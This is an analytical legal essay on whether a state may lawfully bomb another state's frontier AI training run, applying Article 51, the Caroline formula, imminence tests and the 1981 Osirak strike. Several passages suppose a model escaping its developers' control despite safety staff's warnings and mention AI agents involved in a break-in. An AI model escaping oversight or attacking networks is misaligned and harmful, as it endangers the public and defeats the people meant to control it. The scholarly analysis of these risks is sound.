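Since necessity is unlikely to excuse the air strike, State A would turn to self-defence, which requires an armed attack by State B. On day 60 there has been no such attack, because the company is only training a model inside State B and nobody has used force against State A. State A therefore has to argue that an attack is coming, and say who will carry it out and what form it will take. The Caroline formula governs the separate question of how soon the attack must come.

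### What the court has required

The UN Charter does not define an armed attack. The leading account is in the 1986 Nicaragua judgment. The United States had armed and trained the contras, rebels fighting Nicaragua's government, and said it was defending El Salvador, where Nicaragua was allegedly sending weapons to other rebels. The International Court of Justice held that only "the most grave forms of the use of force" are armed attacks. A state can commit one by sending its army across a border, or by sending armed bands to use force on a similar scale. Supplying rebels with weapons is not an armed attack, though it may be unlawful in other ways.

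A state can therefore suffer unlawful force and still have no right to use force in reply. The United States has long disagreed, holding that any unlawful use of force can justify self-defence. This view would help State A little, because training a model is not a use of force at all.

The judgment also allows a state to defend another only if the attacked state has declared that it suffered an attack and has asked for help. No other state may make that assessment for it. State A would therefore need a request from one of its allies to claim that it was defending them, and it could not claim to be defending humanity, because nobody can make such a request on humanity's behalf. The court gave no view on whether a state may respond to an attack that is only imminent, because neither side had raised the question.

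In the Oil Platforms case (2003), the International Court of Justice found the American evidence against Iran weak. It also held that even if Iran was behind every incident before the first American strike, in October 1987, those incidents were not an armed attack on the United States. The missile that hit the tanker Sea Isle City had allegedly come from more than 100 kilometres away, so whoever fired it could not have aimed at that particular ship, only at some target in Kuwaiti waters. Nor had the United States shown that whoever laid the mine that struck the Bridgeton, another ship under its flag, had "the specific intention of harming that ship" or other American vessels. Iran was at war with Iraq at the time, and both sides were laying mines.

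Lawyers disagree about how broadly to read these remarks. On the broad reading, an armed attack must be aimed at the state claiming self-defence. William Taft, then the US State Department's legal adviser, criticised the judgment in 2004 partly because it could be read that way. On the narrow reading, the judges were assessing scattered incidents in a war zone, and the lack of a clear target was one of several reasons for not treating them as an attack. The narrow reading fits the rest of the judgment better, because the court later accepted that the mining of a single warship might count as an armed attack, and did not require intent. *The Oil Platforms Case*, a critique of the judgment, concludes that the court dealt inadequately with the law of self-defence.

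The American strikes also failed the tests of necessity and proportionality. The court called the requirement of necessity "strict and objective" and allowed the United States no discretion in judging it. It noted that the United States had never complained to Iran about military activity on the platforms. It also found the second American operation, which destroyed two Iranian frigates among other targets, out of proportion to a mine that had damaged one warship and killed nobody. State A would be in a worse position, because it would have to show that its bombing was proportionate to an attack that had not happened.

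### An attack that State B intends

A government may fear a foreign training run because the other state could use the finished system against it, the developers could lose control of the system, or someone else could steal or misuse it. A lawyer has to test each of these fears separately because each involves a different attacker, though strategists often treat them as one.

Suppose State A obtains a plan in which State B's defence ministry takes over the finished model and uses it to disable State A's nuclear missiles. A cyber operation that wrecked the missiles would very likely be an armed attack, because bombing them would be one. This scenario fits Article 51 best, since it has an attacker and a victim.

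However, much of what people mean by domination would not involve force. If State B used superintelligence to take over State A's export markets and read its diplomatic cables, State A might lose its position in the world without suffering an armed attack. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that a bid for total dominance is itself the aggression, but they do not address this difference.

Even the plan to disable the missiles is not yet an attack. The company is building a capability, and it will stay a capability until somebody in State B decides to use it. International law generally leaves states free to build dangerous things. In the Nicaragua case, the International Court of Justice said that no rule limits a sovereign state's armaments unless the state has accepted it. The Court also noted that American officials had sometimes cited a foreign state's level of armaments as a reason to intervene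 there, but it treated this as a statement of policy, not of law.

The court took a similar line on nuclear weapons in its 1996 advisory opinion. Some governments had argued that merely possessing them was an unlawful threat. The judges accepted that possession might justify an inference that the owner was prepared to use them, but said that the lawfulness of the threat depended on the use the owner had in mind. If a finished warhead in its silo is not an armed attack, a half-trained model can hardly be one. Software planted in another state's networks is a closer comparison, though State B's model has not left State B. According to *Artificial Intelligence and the Prohibition on the Use of Force* (Buchan 2026), state practice indicates that planting software capable of attack in this way is not a use of force, however serious the intrusion, though putting a military AI system in another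 state's networks may be an unlawful threat.

Evidence about State B's decisions, such as an order to prepare the operation or an ultimatum, would therefore help State A more than evidence about the model's power. But a threat is a ground for self-defence only if the attack itself is imminent.

Most legal writing on AI and force concerns systems that states have already deployed, but Corn and Jensen's *Attacking Big Data*, from the Lieber Institute, considers whether China's development of AI could itself entitle the United States to defend itself. The paper concludes that this development is "extremely unlikely" to be a use of force or an imminent armed attack, and so rules out self-defence. It discusses the AI race in general, however, and its wording does not entirely exclude self-defence in a case with a captured war plan.

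### A system that nobody controls

If the company lost control of its model, the result could be far worse than any attack State B would plan, because State B's own people might die too. But nobody would be attacking State A, since the company does not want the system to escape and State B's government would be among the victims.

Writers now debate whether an accident with AI can be a use of force at all. Most think a state breaches Article 2(4) only if it intends to use force, though Buchan shows that they can mean different things by this. The strictest version requires the state to hit the target it aimed at. The most popular requires an intention to use force against the state that suffers it. The loosest requires only that the state meant to use force against someone, even if its missile lands in the wrong country. A runaway model would not be a use of force under any of these versions,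 because nobody launched it as a weapon.

Buchan rejects the arguments for requiring intent. Writers who require it often cite the American bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, which the United States blamed on an outdated map. Because China did not expressly accuse the United States of breaching Article 2(4), the UN Charter's ban on force, they infer that China saw no breach without hostile intent. Buchan replies that China called the bombing an attack and a violation of international law "whether deliberate or not", while Russia and Iraq said that it violated the Charter. This is weak evidence because, as he admits, none of the three cited the ban on force by name. Recent government statements on cyber operations support him better. Australia and New Zealand, for instance, take into account effects that are "intended or reasonably expected", and a state can expect an effect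 that it does not want.

To avoid holding states responsible for every mishap, Buchan requires proof of causation, meaning that the harm would not have happened but for the state's conduct and that a reasonable state in the same position could have foreseen it. Some courts ask instead whether the harm was a direct or a proximate result, but he thinks the directness test misses too much of the indirect damage AI can do and the proximity test is vague. Under his test, a state uses force if its surveillance drone crashes on a village across the border because the state flew it into a forecast storm, but not if freak weather brought the drone down.

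Buchan's hardest case resembles the one State A fears. A state sends software into a foreign network to copy files, but the software learns to shut the network down instead. Buchan would hold the state responsible if it released the software without being reasonably confident about how it would behave. As far as he understood, AI could not yet develop attack abilities that nobody had given it. The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 makes that view less reassuring, although OpenAI was testing the agents involved for hacking skill.

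State A could borrow some of this reasoning. The safety staff in State B had told their managers in writing that they could not contain the model, so its escape was foreseeable. If it got out and shut down State A's hospitals, State A could argue that State B had used force without intending to. But in Buchan's cases a state sends its own system to operate against or inside another state, while here a company is training a model on machines in its own country. Buchan also discusses only the ban on force in Article 2(4), and not every use of force is an armed attack. The Tallinn Manual does apply foreseeability to armed attacks, but it considers the effects of a cyber operation that somebody has carried out, whereas State A wants to bomb before any harm occurs.

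Lawyers have also begun to ask who is responsible when an AI system's mistake starts a conflict, for example when an automated air defence system misidentifies an airliner as a missile. Neither the Charter nor the Commission's articles specify how careful a state must be to avoid using force in mistaken self-defence. In 1988 the crew of the American warship Vincennes mistook an Iranian airliner for a fighter and shot it down. The United States suggested that it might not be responsible for a genuine mistake, and several other governments seemed to agree. Iran denied that the shooting was a mistake, and argued that even a mistake would have been gross negligence.

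Marko Milanovic has tentatively suggested excusing an honest and reasonable mistake when a state has to react on the spot. A state that relied on a poorly tested AI system would struggle to argue that its mistake was reasonable. State A may also be mistaken in thinking that an attack is coming, but Milanovic's suggestion would probably not protect it, because it has had sixty days to decide, while the crew of the Vincennes had minutes.

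### A stolen or misused system

If spies from State C instead copied the model and used it to black out State A's cities, that might well be an armed attack, but by State C. State B would only have guarded the model badly. The court held in the Nicaragua case that deliberately arming rebels is not an armed attack, so careless security is not one either.

Buchan does treat a state as a legal cause of civilian deaths if it deploys an AI system that it should know is easy to hack, and a hacker reprograms the system to attack civilians. If the state's security was rigorous and the hack was unforeseeable, he blames only the hacker. By analogy, State B might bear some responsibility for an attack with a model it had failed to protect. The analogy is weak, though, because Buchan's state deploys the system itself, whereas the spies would take State B's model home and launch it from there.

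The thief might be a terrorist group. Since the attacks of 11 September 2001, the United States and some other governments have claimed a right to use force against armed groups in states that are "unwilling or unable" to stop them. Many states dispute this, and in its 2004 opinion on Israel's wall the ICJ described Article 51 as applying to an attack by one state on another. Even governments that accept the doctrine would expect State A to identify a group that had attacked it or was about to. The chance that a group will one day steal the model does not justify bombing State B, and once a group had a copy, bombing the data centre would not take it away.

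### The company and the state

The model belongs to a private company, and a state is not responsible for everything people do on its territory. Under the Commission's articles, the acts of a state's own organs, such as its army and intelligence agencies, are always acts of the state, even when officials exceed their orders. A company's acts become the state's only in particular circumstances, such as when the company exercises governmental powers, when the state instructs or controls it, or when the state later adopts its conduct. In 1980 the ICJ held that Iran had become responsible for the students' occupation of the American embassy in Tehran because its leaders had endorsed it.

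The threshold for control is high. In the Nicaragua case, the International Court of Justice found too little evidence to attribute the contras' military operations to the United States, even though the contras depended heavily on American money and training. A tax break or a cheap electricity contract for State B's company would fall far short of the control required. If State B's army had commissioned the run and directed the work, the training would be State B's conduct. State A would then have proved that State B was building a capability, but it would still have to show an attack.

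Under the court's judgment in the Corfu Channel case, State B also has a duty not to knowingly allow its territory to be used for acts contrary to the rights of other states. If its government had read the safety staff's warnings and done nothing, State A might accuse it of breaching that duty. A breach could justify countermeasures but not a bombing.

### Whether effects should count instead of motives

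State A's lawyers could object that all this gives too much weight to State B's intentions, since a runaway system would kill people just as a missile would. In March 2026 Marques, a doctoral researcher in law, argued that international law is moving towards judging operations by their effects and by what states could foresee, because it may be impossible to reconstruct the human intentions behind an opaque AI system. Buchan argues that intent is hard to prove against a state, and that requiring it leaves the victims of accidents without the protection of Article 2(4). State A would say that if a use of force needs no intent, neither does an armed attack, and that an attack that might kill everyone is as grave as an attack can be.

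State A would also cite the 1996 opinion in which the ICJ left open whether a state could use nuclear weapons to defend its survival. The judges split seven to seven on that passage, and the president, Mohammed Bedjaoui, cast the deciding vote. The court referred to "the fundamental right of every State to survival" and treated the right of self-defence as following from it. State A would argue that if self-defence exists to protect survival, it should not matter whether the threat comes from an enemy or from an accident.

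The argument from effects is strongest after something has happened. Effects can show how serious an attack was, or how much harm a state must answer for, but they cannot show that anybody has attacked. Marques cites the phrase "scale and effects" from the Nicaragua judgment as authority that intentions do not matter, but the passage does not mention intentions. The judges were comparing armed bands with a regular army. Governments have also treated accidents differently from attacks, even when the effects were enormous. The April 1986 explosion at Chernobyl spread radioactive fallout across much of Europe. Other governments criticised the Soviet Union for its secrecy, but none claimed to have suffered an armed attack.

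But the opinion concerned a state that already had a right to defend itself, and in the sentence about survival the judges said that self-defence must accord with Article 51. The court was also evenly divided and could not answer the question before it, so the opinion is poor authority for a new right to use force. State B has a right to survival too, so it could also rely on the sentence about survival.

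The Security Council, by contrast, can act on a threat to the peace even when there is no attacker. In 2014 it found that the Ebola outbreak in West Africa was such a threat, though it did not authorise force. It could find the same of a training run that was slipping out of control, unless a permanent member vetoed the resolution.

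## The Caroline formula and the meaning of imminence

Suppose State B's defence ministry has approved the plan to use the model against State A's nuclear missiles, and State A's spies have a copy of the plan. State A would still have to show that the attack was close enough to justify force now, and the UN Charter does not say how close that is. To decide, lawyers usually start from the diplomatic quarrel over the steamboat Caroline.

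### The raid and the letters

In December 1837 rebels rose against the British colonial government of Upper Canada, now southern Ontario. Government forces soon beat them, and their leader, William Lyon Mackenzie, took refuge on Navy Island, a British island in the Niagara River above the falls. He and his followers, many of them Americans, shelled the Canadian mainland and shipping on the river. The Caroline, an American steamer, ferried arms and supplies to them. On the night of 29 December Canadian militiamen crossed to the New York bank, where the steamer was docked, set it on fire and cast it adrift. The raid probably killed one American.

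The United States protested that Britain had attacked a neutral country. Britain answered that the American authorities were, as one colonial official wrote in 1838, "either unable or unwilling" to stop the threat from their territory. The dispute became more dangerous when New York charged Alexander McLeod, a British subject, with murder over the raid. In March 1841 Henry Fox, the British minister in Washington, demanded McLeod's release and called the raid a justifiable use of force against an "unprovoked attack" by British rebels and American pirates. His note survives in an 1841 newspaper held by the University of South Carolina Libraries.

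Daniel Webster, the new Secretary of State, replied on 24 April 1841 that Britain had to show a necessity of self-defence that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". It also had to show that the raiders had done "nothing unreasonable or excessive". In practice, according to the longer extract in *A Return to the Caroline Correspondence, 1838–1842* (2017), a lecture handout, Britain would have to prove that warning the people on board was impracticable or useless, that the raiders could not have waited for daylight, and that seizing the boat would not have been enough.

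In 1842 Webster sent the same passage to Lord Ashburton, whom Britain had sent to Washington to settle several disputes. Ashburton accepted the test and argued that the raid had met it. He asked Webster to imagine being struck down by a man who stands on ground Webster has no right to enter but whose weapon can reach him. He then asked how long Webster would have to wait for the proper authority to help. Ashburton also said the raiders had expected to find the boat at Navy Island, on the British side, and had attacked at night to keep deaths low. But he regretted that Britain had not explained and apologised at once, and Webster let the matter rest. According to Waxman (2018), in *The 'Caroline' Affair in the Evolving International Law of Self-Defense*, the two men agreed on the law and agreed to disagree on the facts.

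### What the formula requires

"Instant" rules out a need to act that will arise only later, and "overwhelming" rules out a threat that a state could tolerate. A state has a choice of means if a warning, a seizure or a request to the other government would work. It has a moment for deliberation if it can spend a month weighing those options. Even a state that passes all these tests must do no more than necessity requires. Webster wrote that the act must be "limited by that necessity, and kept clearly within it".

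The formula does not contain the word "imminent." Webster described the defender's position, and later lawyers inferred from it how close the attack must be. A defender clearly has no choice of means when the attack is minutes away, but it may also have none when the attack is months away and today is the last day anyone can stop it. Much of the modern dispute is about whether the second situation counts as imminent.

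Read literally, the formula is almost impossible to satisfy. *Taming the Doctrine of Pre-Emption* (Deeks, 2015) reports the political scientist Michael Doyle's observation that virtually no use of force in history has met it. Even the militiamen at Niagara had time to plan their raid.

The incident is also a weak precedent for striking first. In a history of the raid that Waxman reviewed, the Canadian law professor Craig Forcese emphasises that the rebels had occupied British territory and begun shelling weeks before. Forcese therefore sees the raid as an effort to weaken an attack already under way, and Waxman admits that he had described it wrongly in the past. State A has a weaker case than the Canadians had, because nobody has fired on it.

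The governments of the time also did not separate necessity from self-defence, the two pleas State A would have to choose between. Kearley notes in *Raising the Caroline* that Britain claimed both self-preservation and self-defence. The boat was private and the United States had attacked nobody, which today would suggest a plea of necessity. The International Law Commission lists the Caroline among its precedents for that plea. According to its 2001 commentary, the incident really involved necessity, at a time when the law on force had a quite different basis. States could then go to war as a matter of policy, and no treaty like the Charter prohibited it.

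Green's *Docking the Caroline* records that some scholars doubt the formula has much to do with the law since 1945. It has lasted because governments and tribunals keep quoting it. The Nuremberg tribunal used it to reject the argument that Germany invaded Norway in 1940 to forestall an Allied landing. Both sides in the modern debate rely on it but disagree about how it fits Article 51.

### Waiting for the attack

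The disagreement is easier to follow if State B's plan has dates. Today is day 60, and training ends on day 120. On day 121 the company copies the model's weights, the file of numbers that training produces, to the defence ministry. The ministry installs the model on its own machines on day 140 and attacks the missiles on day 150. State A could bomb before the run starts, before it ends, before the company copies the weights or before the ministry deploys the model.

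On the strictest reading of Article 51, State A must wait until day 150. The lawyers Ian Brownlie, Louis Henkin and Philip Jessup took the words "if an armed attack occurs" to mean that no right of self-defence exists before an attack. Henkin added a practical argument that an actual attack is clear and difficult to fabricate. A government that fears an attack can still go to the Security Council.

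Deeks calls this a minority view, which may be true among scholars but is less obviously true among governments. In 2005 the Non-Aligned Movement, a group of more than a hundred states, described Article 51 as restrictive and said that nobody should rewrite or reinterpret it.

Even strict readers allow a state to act slightly before an attack lands. Brownlie accepted that a navy might intercept a hostile fleet on the high seas if the fleet's government had announced that it intended to attack. The Israeli lawyer Yoram Dinstein calls this "interceptive" self-defence, because he thinks an attack begins once the other side has irrevocably committed itself to it. Scholars therefore cite Dinstein on both sides of the debate. Deeks lists him among those who would let a state strike before it is hit, while Leys, in *Autonomous Weapon Systems, International Crises, and Anticipatory Self-Defense*,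 quotes him as saying that Article 51 excludes preventive force.

Interception might let State A act on day 149, once the ministry had begun breaking into the missile networks. By then the model would be running elsewhere, so bombing the company's data centre would not stop it. State A would have to find and strike the ministry's machines, which could be spread over several sites because running a finished model takes far fewer chips than training one.

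### An imminent attack

Many lawyers think a state may strike first if an attack on it is imminent. They argue that by calling self-defence an "inherent" right, the drafters of Article 51 preserved the right as it stood before 1945, including the Caroline formula. In 2004 a panel set up by the UN Secretary-General agreed that long-established law lets a threatened state take military action if the attack is imminent, nothing else would deflect it and the action is proportionate.

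Little state practice supports this view. Supporters cite the Netherlands, which declared war on Japan on 8 December 1941, before Japan attacked the Dutch East Indies. Their main example is Israel's destruction of the Egyptian air force in June 1967, after Egypt had massed troops on the border and closed the Straits of Tiran. Israel met little criticism at the UN. But it had initially told the Security Council that Egyptian forces moved first, so governments that stayed quiet were not clearly accepting a right to strike before an attack.

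The International Court of Justice has not decided whether a state may use force in self-defence against an imminent attack. It declined to answer in the Nicaragua case, and again in 2005, when Uganda defended its military operations in the Congo. But in the 2005 judgment it said that Article 51 does not allow force to protect "perceived security interests" beyond the article's strict limits, and it pointed to the Security Council as an alternative. State B would rely heavily on that passage.

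On the panel's test, State A could probably act only in the last few days before day 150, once the ministry had installed the model and was preparing the operation. Day 140 might still be too early, since ten days would leave time to go to the Council or to disconnect the missiles from any network an intruder could reach. In an article that Deeks quotes, law professor Matthew Waxman argues that a state that waits makes fewer mistakes, because an adversary's real intentions are more likely to show by the time it is about to attack.

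Day 60 is far outside this reading. The panel discussed a similar case, in which a state acquires the ability to make nuclear weapons with allegedly hostile intent. It said that anyone with good evidence should take it to the Security Council. It thought that unilateral preventive action, even if well founded, was too great a risk to a world order still built on non-intervention.

### Bethlehem's factors and the last window

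Other lawyers keep the word "imminent" but no longer treat it as a matter of time alone. In 2012 Daniel Bethlehem, a former legal adviser to the British Foreign Office, published sixteen principles on self-defence against armed groups. The eighth sets out five factors for deciding whether an attack is imminent:

- the nature and immediacy of the threat
- the probability of an attack
- whether the attack would belong to a continuing pattern of armed activity
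- the likely scale of the attack and of the damage
- the likelihood of later opportunities to act effectively while doing less harm to others

A state need not know exactly where an attack will happen or what form it will take, provided it has a reasonable and objective basis for concluding that an attack is imminent. The United States adopted these factors in 2016, and the attorneys general of Britain and Australia, Jeremy Wright and George Brandis, did so in speeches in 2017.

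The principles remain controversial. The South African lawyer Dire Tladi objected that they would permit force on the territory of a state that had done nothing wrong. They also concern armed groups that have usually attacked before, whereas State B has not.

Bethlehem's factors would probably not support bombing on day 60. The damage would be enormous and the captured plan makes an attack fairly likely, but the attack is ninety days off and belongs to no pattern of violence. State A also has a later and less harmful opportunity to act, because it can send the shutdown command next week or next month. The case for bombing could quickly become stronger if the facts changed. For example, if the company removed the shut-off from its chips, State A would lose its best alternative.

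The last-window test gives most weight to the fifth factor, treating an attack as imminent once the defender's last good chance to stop it is about to pass. Its best-known supporter is Michael Schmitt, the American lawyer who led the work on the Tallinn Manual. Brandis similarly said in 2017 that a state may act if the attacker is clearly committed to an armed attack and the victim will otherwise lose its last chance to defend itself effectively.

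Deeks gives the example of a state with concrete intelligence that a neighbour is about to hand nuclear weapons to a terrorist group. On this view, the state could attack the storage site now because it might never find the weapons again once they are handed over. A general worry that the neighbour might hand them over some day would not be enough.

Copying the weights is State B's equivalent of the handover. Once the company has sent the file to the ministry, bombing the company would not undo the transfer. The last window therefore closes around day 120, and a strike on day 60 would be two months early. State A could argue that the window closes sooner because the ministry could take an unfinished saved copy on day 90 and complete the training in a bunker, but it would need evidence that such a move was coming.

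The version of the test that Deeks describes also requires the attacker to have both the intent and the capacity to attack. State B lacks that capacity until the model works, so State A's window for a lawful strike would open at the end of training and might close within hours. If the company copied its saved versions to the ministry throughout the run, State A might have no window at all. Brandis's version does not mention capacity and would allow a strike shortly before day 120. The Tallinn Manual's experts were stricter about preparation. They thought that a state merely acquiring the means for a future attack does not meet the test, even if it has planted software in another state's networks, unless it has decided to use the software.

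The distinction between preparation and attack matters because, as Lubin finds in *Technology and the Law of Jus Ante Bellum*, the Charter does little to regulate peacetime preparation for war, including the development of military AI. He considers this a serious gap and wants the law to examine preparations much earlier. A state that bombed a training run would be using force to make up for this lack of regulation.

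### The 2002 American strategy

The US *National Security Strategy* of September 2002, published a year after the 9/11 attacks, went furthest. The Bush administration argued that the idea of an imminent threat had to adapt because enemies with weapons of mass destruction could strike with little or no warning. It also argued that the risk of inaction grows with the threat, and would not rule out acting first "even if uncertainty remains as to the time and place of the enemy's attack".

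Deeks reads the strategy as defending "pre-emptive" force, her middle category for force against an attack that is likely and fairly near but not yet imminent. Doyle and others read it as a claim to preventive self-defence. The second reading seems better, because a government that does not know when or where an attack will happen can hardly show that it is close.

This is the only reading under which State A could easily defend bombing on day 60. It could also have bombed on day 1, or before the chips arrived, when fewer people would have been in the building. The strategy has no obvious rule requiring State A to wait for a run to begin, since a planned run is almost as dangerous as one that has just started. A government could apply the same logic to a chip factory or a university department.

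The strategy is weak evidence of law. Deeks notes that the United States defended its 2003 invasion of Iraq with Security Council resolutions, not with the new doctrine, and that the American strategy of 2010 did not discuss using force before an attack. Britain's attorney general told Parliament in 2004 that international law does not authorise a pre-emptive strike against a more remote threat. Other governments have made looser statements about terrorism, missiles and weapons of mass destruction, including Japan about North Korea in 2003 and Russia about missile-defence sites in Poland in 2012. But governments have seldom relied on such claims to justify actual attacks, though Israel did when it bombed the Osirak reactor in 1981. Deeks suggests that governments may keep making these claims partly to deter others, or to make narrower claims sound moderate.

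### Does a closing window mean an attack is coming?

The obvious objection to the last-window test is that a window shows when a strike would be easiest but is poor evidence that the other side means to attack. In 1914 Helmuth von Moltke, chief of the German general staff, thought war should come sooner rather than later because Russia would finish rearming by about 1917. His window may well have been closing, but that was no evidence that Russia planned to attack Germany when its army was ready.

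Supporters can answer that the test also requires a committed attacker, which meets the objection in principle. But a government will find it much easier to prove the window than the commitment, because construction schedules and electricity bills are easier to obtain than evidence of another government's decisions. In the example, the captured plan is the evidence of commitment. Without it, State A would know only that a powerful model would be finished in sixty days, and could only guess about an attack.

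The test can also work against the state that uses it. Suppose State B learns that State A's bombers are armed and will take off on Friday. State B faces an attack with a known attacker, date and target, and may have only one chance to hit the bombers on the ground. State B's claim to anticipatory self-defence would be much better than State A's. Doyle warns that unless states agree on what counts as a threat, each will be pre-empting the others' preventive strikes.

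The reply is that waiting may be fatal. Dinstein thinks it absurd to make a state absorb a devastating blow to prove that it is acting in self-defence. The American lawyer Thomas Franck, whom Leys quotes, similarly denied that any law should force a state to await "a first, perhaps decisive, military strike". If the ministry's operation disabled every missile at once, State A would have no second chance. Christopher Greenwood, later a judge of the International Court of Justice, argued that an attack with weapons of mass destruction can count as imminent when a conventional one would not, because a government cannot protect its people once such an attack has begun.

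This is a good argument against making State A wait until day 150, but a much weaker one for bombing on day 60. Greenwood also wanted evidence that the other side possesses the weapon and intends to use it, and on day 60 State B's model is only half trained. During the next sixty days State B might cancel the plan or the model might turn out to be mediocre, and State A would learn of either if its spies were still in place. Deeks notes that satellites and drones can watch a site for weeks, which reduces the danger of waiting. They help less here because a photograph of a data centre shows its size and cooling but not what the model can do.

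Acting early also risks catastrophe. On 27 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, American warships dropped practice depth charges to force the Soviet submarine B-59 to the surface. The crew had been out of contact with Soviet command for two days and thought the Americans were trying to kill them. The second-in-command, Vasili Arkhipov, did not believe they were under attack and refused to agree to launch the boat's nuclear torpedoes. To some of the crew, the necessity must have seemed instant and overwhelming, but they were wrong. Leys worries about machines making such decisions too fast for a person to object, although he thinks that autonomous weapons with the right rules could make escalation less likely.

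Some lawyers hope that AI itself will solve the problem of prediction. Grimal and Pollard, in *Embodied Artificial Intelligence and Jus ad Bellum Necessity* (2022), would allow a sufficiently capable AI system to authorise force against a grave threat that is not yet imminent. They compare the system to a chess engine that calculates the whole game. If the system could work out in 2021 that a threat would leave no alternative to force by 2029, the law could treat force in 2021 as a last resort. They concede that current law does not generally allow this, and that it is almost impossible to call force a last resort when the threat is years away.

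Their comparison with a chess engine is flawed because the engine knows the rules and can see the whole board, whereas State A's system would have to predict a secretive government's choices and the behaviour of a model that does not yet exist. State B would also have no reason to trust the forecast, and could run its own system and publish a different one.

### Necessity and proportionality

Even if a state passes one of these tests, its response must still be necessary and proportionate, a requirement the ICJ has called a rule of customary law. Both limits go back at least to Webster's rule against excess.

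Necessity in self-defence concerns alternatives and timing. In the Nicaragua case, the court found the American measures unnecessary partly because they came months after El Salvador's government had repulsed the rebels' main offensive. State A would have the opposite problem, since it would be acting months before the attack. If the shutdown command would stop the run, bombing would be unnecessary, and State A could not claim that it had "no choice of means". Webster's questions also apply here. Did State A warn the people in the building? Could it have waited until they had gone home? Would disabling the chips have been enough?

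Every target needs its own justification. In the Oil Platforms case, the court noted that American forces had attacked one platform as a "target of opportunity", not one they had previously identified as an appropriate military target. If State A's pilots also bombed the company's offices or a nearby chip warehouse, State A would have to show that those strikes were also necessary to stop the attack on its missiles.

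Proportionality is harder to apply because lawyers measure it in two ways. One compares the force used with the scale of the attack. The other, which Roberto Ago preferred in his work for the Commission, asks how much force the defender needs to halt and repel the attack, even if that is more than the attacker used. When no attack has happened, the first method depends entirely on a forecast, so a government that expects extinction could call almost any force proportionate, including a nuclear strike on the data centre. The second method limits the government more, because the force needed to stop one training run stays the same however severe the predicted attack.

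Even a proportionate strike must obey the law of armed conflict, as the ICJ said in its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons. That law forbids attacks on civilian objects, and a company's data centre is normally one. The captured plan would help State A's case, because a building's intended military use can make it a lawful target. State A would still have to take precautions to spare the staff and avoid civilian harm that was excessive in relation to the expected military advantage.

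The advantage might be small, because the company could start again from its saved copies and State A would have to return each time. Each raid would need new proof that an attack was still coming. After the second or third raid, State A would be using bombing to enforce a ban on training, which would be hard to describe as a response limited to stopping one attack.

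## The 1981 Osirak strike and its condemnation

The closest precedent for an air strike on State B's data centre is Israel's bombing of an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981. Israel said it had to destroy the reactor before Iraq finished it, and called the raid self-defence. No other government supported it in the UN debates that followed.

### The raid

On the evening of Sunday 7 June 1981, eight Israeli F-16s and six F-15s flew to the Tuwaitha research centre near Baghdad and attacked a reactor that France was building there. Iraq called it Tamuz-1, but it is better known as Osirak. The two-minute raid effectively destroyed the 275-million-dollar reactor and killed four people, including a French technician. Ruys (2018), in *Israel's Airstrike Against Iraq's Osiraq Nuclear Reactor*, describes the raid as the first time that one country openly attacked another's nuclear facilities.

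Israel struck late on a Sunday because it expected the workers to have left. The next day it told the Security Council that no foreign experts had been harmed, which was wrong. State A could similarly misjudge whether staff are working in the data centre at night.

The reactor was unfinished and had no fuel in it. Iraq belonged to the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, so it had promised not to acquire nuclear weapons. It had also accepted inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. France had already delivered about 12 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, which can be used in a reactor or a bomb. Inspectors last checked the uranium in January 1981 and found none missing.

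The 1981 strike followed earlier attacks on Iraq's nuclear programme. In April 1979 an explosion in France destroyed the reactor's core before it was shipped to Iraq. In June 1980 an assassin in Paris killed an Egyptian technician working for the Iraqi programme, and that September two aircraft with Iranian markings attacked Tuwaitha without success. Some people suspected Israel, which denied having attacked Iraq's nuclear installations before 7 June. If Israel was behind all of these attacks, the sequence resembles the ladder of escalation in Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, because bombing followed when sabotage failed to stop the project.

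### Israel's case

At the UN Security Council's *2280th Meeting* (1981), on 12 June, Israel's ambassador, Yehuda Blum, argued that Iraq was preparing to destroy his country. He said Iraq had fought Israel in 1948, 1967 and 1973, had refused to sign an armistice in 1949 and still considered itself at war. A senior Iraqi official had said in 1977 that "the Arabs must get an atom bomb". Blum saw no innocent reason for a country with so much oil to have a nuclear programme. He said Iraq had insisted on weapons-grade fuel when less enriched fuel was available, and had bought a laboratory that could extract plutonium, which is also commonly used in bombs.

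The obvious answer to these suspicions was that Iraq belonged to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and Blum disputed that answer at the UN Security Council's *2288th Meeting* (1981) a week later. He relied on a memorandum by three French scientists, which said that Iraq could reject individual inspectors, and that those it accepted came no more than three or four times a year, gave notice and saw only what Iraq had declared. In November 1980 Iraq had kept inspectors out altogether because of its war with Iran. Blum also quoted a Washington Post article which pointed out that a state breaks the rules only when it diverts material, perhaps a few days before it has a bomb.

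Israel said it acted in June because the reactor would start up within weeks, by early September at the latest. Once it was "hot", Blum said, bombing it would spread radioactive fallout over Baghdad and gravely harm tens of thousands of people. For the same reason, Israel had spared two smaller Iraqi reactors that were already running. It had also asked Iraq's suppliers to stop helping, but they had not.

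This was an early version of the last-window test, and it did not fit the Caroline formula. Blum called it absurd to apply that formula to a state facing nuclear destruction, and argued that the scope of self-defence had grown with the power of weapons. He quoted Humphrey Waldock, then president of the International Court of Justice, who had written that a state need not wait for "the first and perhaps fatal blow". Iraq replied that Israel had left out Waldock's requirement that the attack be imminent.

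Israel could hardly have met that requirement even on its own account of the facts. Blum said Iraq could have acquired a nuclear-weapons capability "by the mid-1980s". The French lawyer Georges Fischer, whom Ruys cites, noted that Israel had acknowledged that Iraq could not have had a bomb before 1985. Israel therefore struck about four years before the nuclear attack it feared could have happened.

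### Could Iraq have made a bomb at Osirak?

France and the IAEA both contradicted Israel's evidence. At the UN Security Council's *2282nd Meeting* (1981), on 15 June, the French ambassador said that the Iraqi reactors were exact copies of two that France used for civilian research. He added that a country wanting a bomb would choose simpler methods, such as buying centrifuges to enrich uranium.

Sigvard Eklund, director general of the International Atomic Energy Agency, told the UN Security Council how his inspectors would detect an Iraqi attempt to make material for a bomb. To use the enriched uranium, Iraq would have to remove fuel elements, which the inspectors counted and checked for dummies. To make plutonium in quantity, it would have to surround the reactor's core with a blanket of natural or depleted uranium, which any visiting inspector would see. He also rejected an Israeli claim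 about a secret laboratory beneath the reactor. The inspectors knew the room well, and it held machinery for the control rods and could not have been used to produce plutonium.

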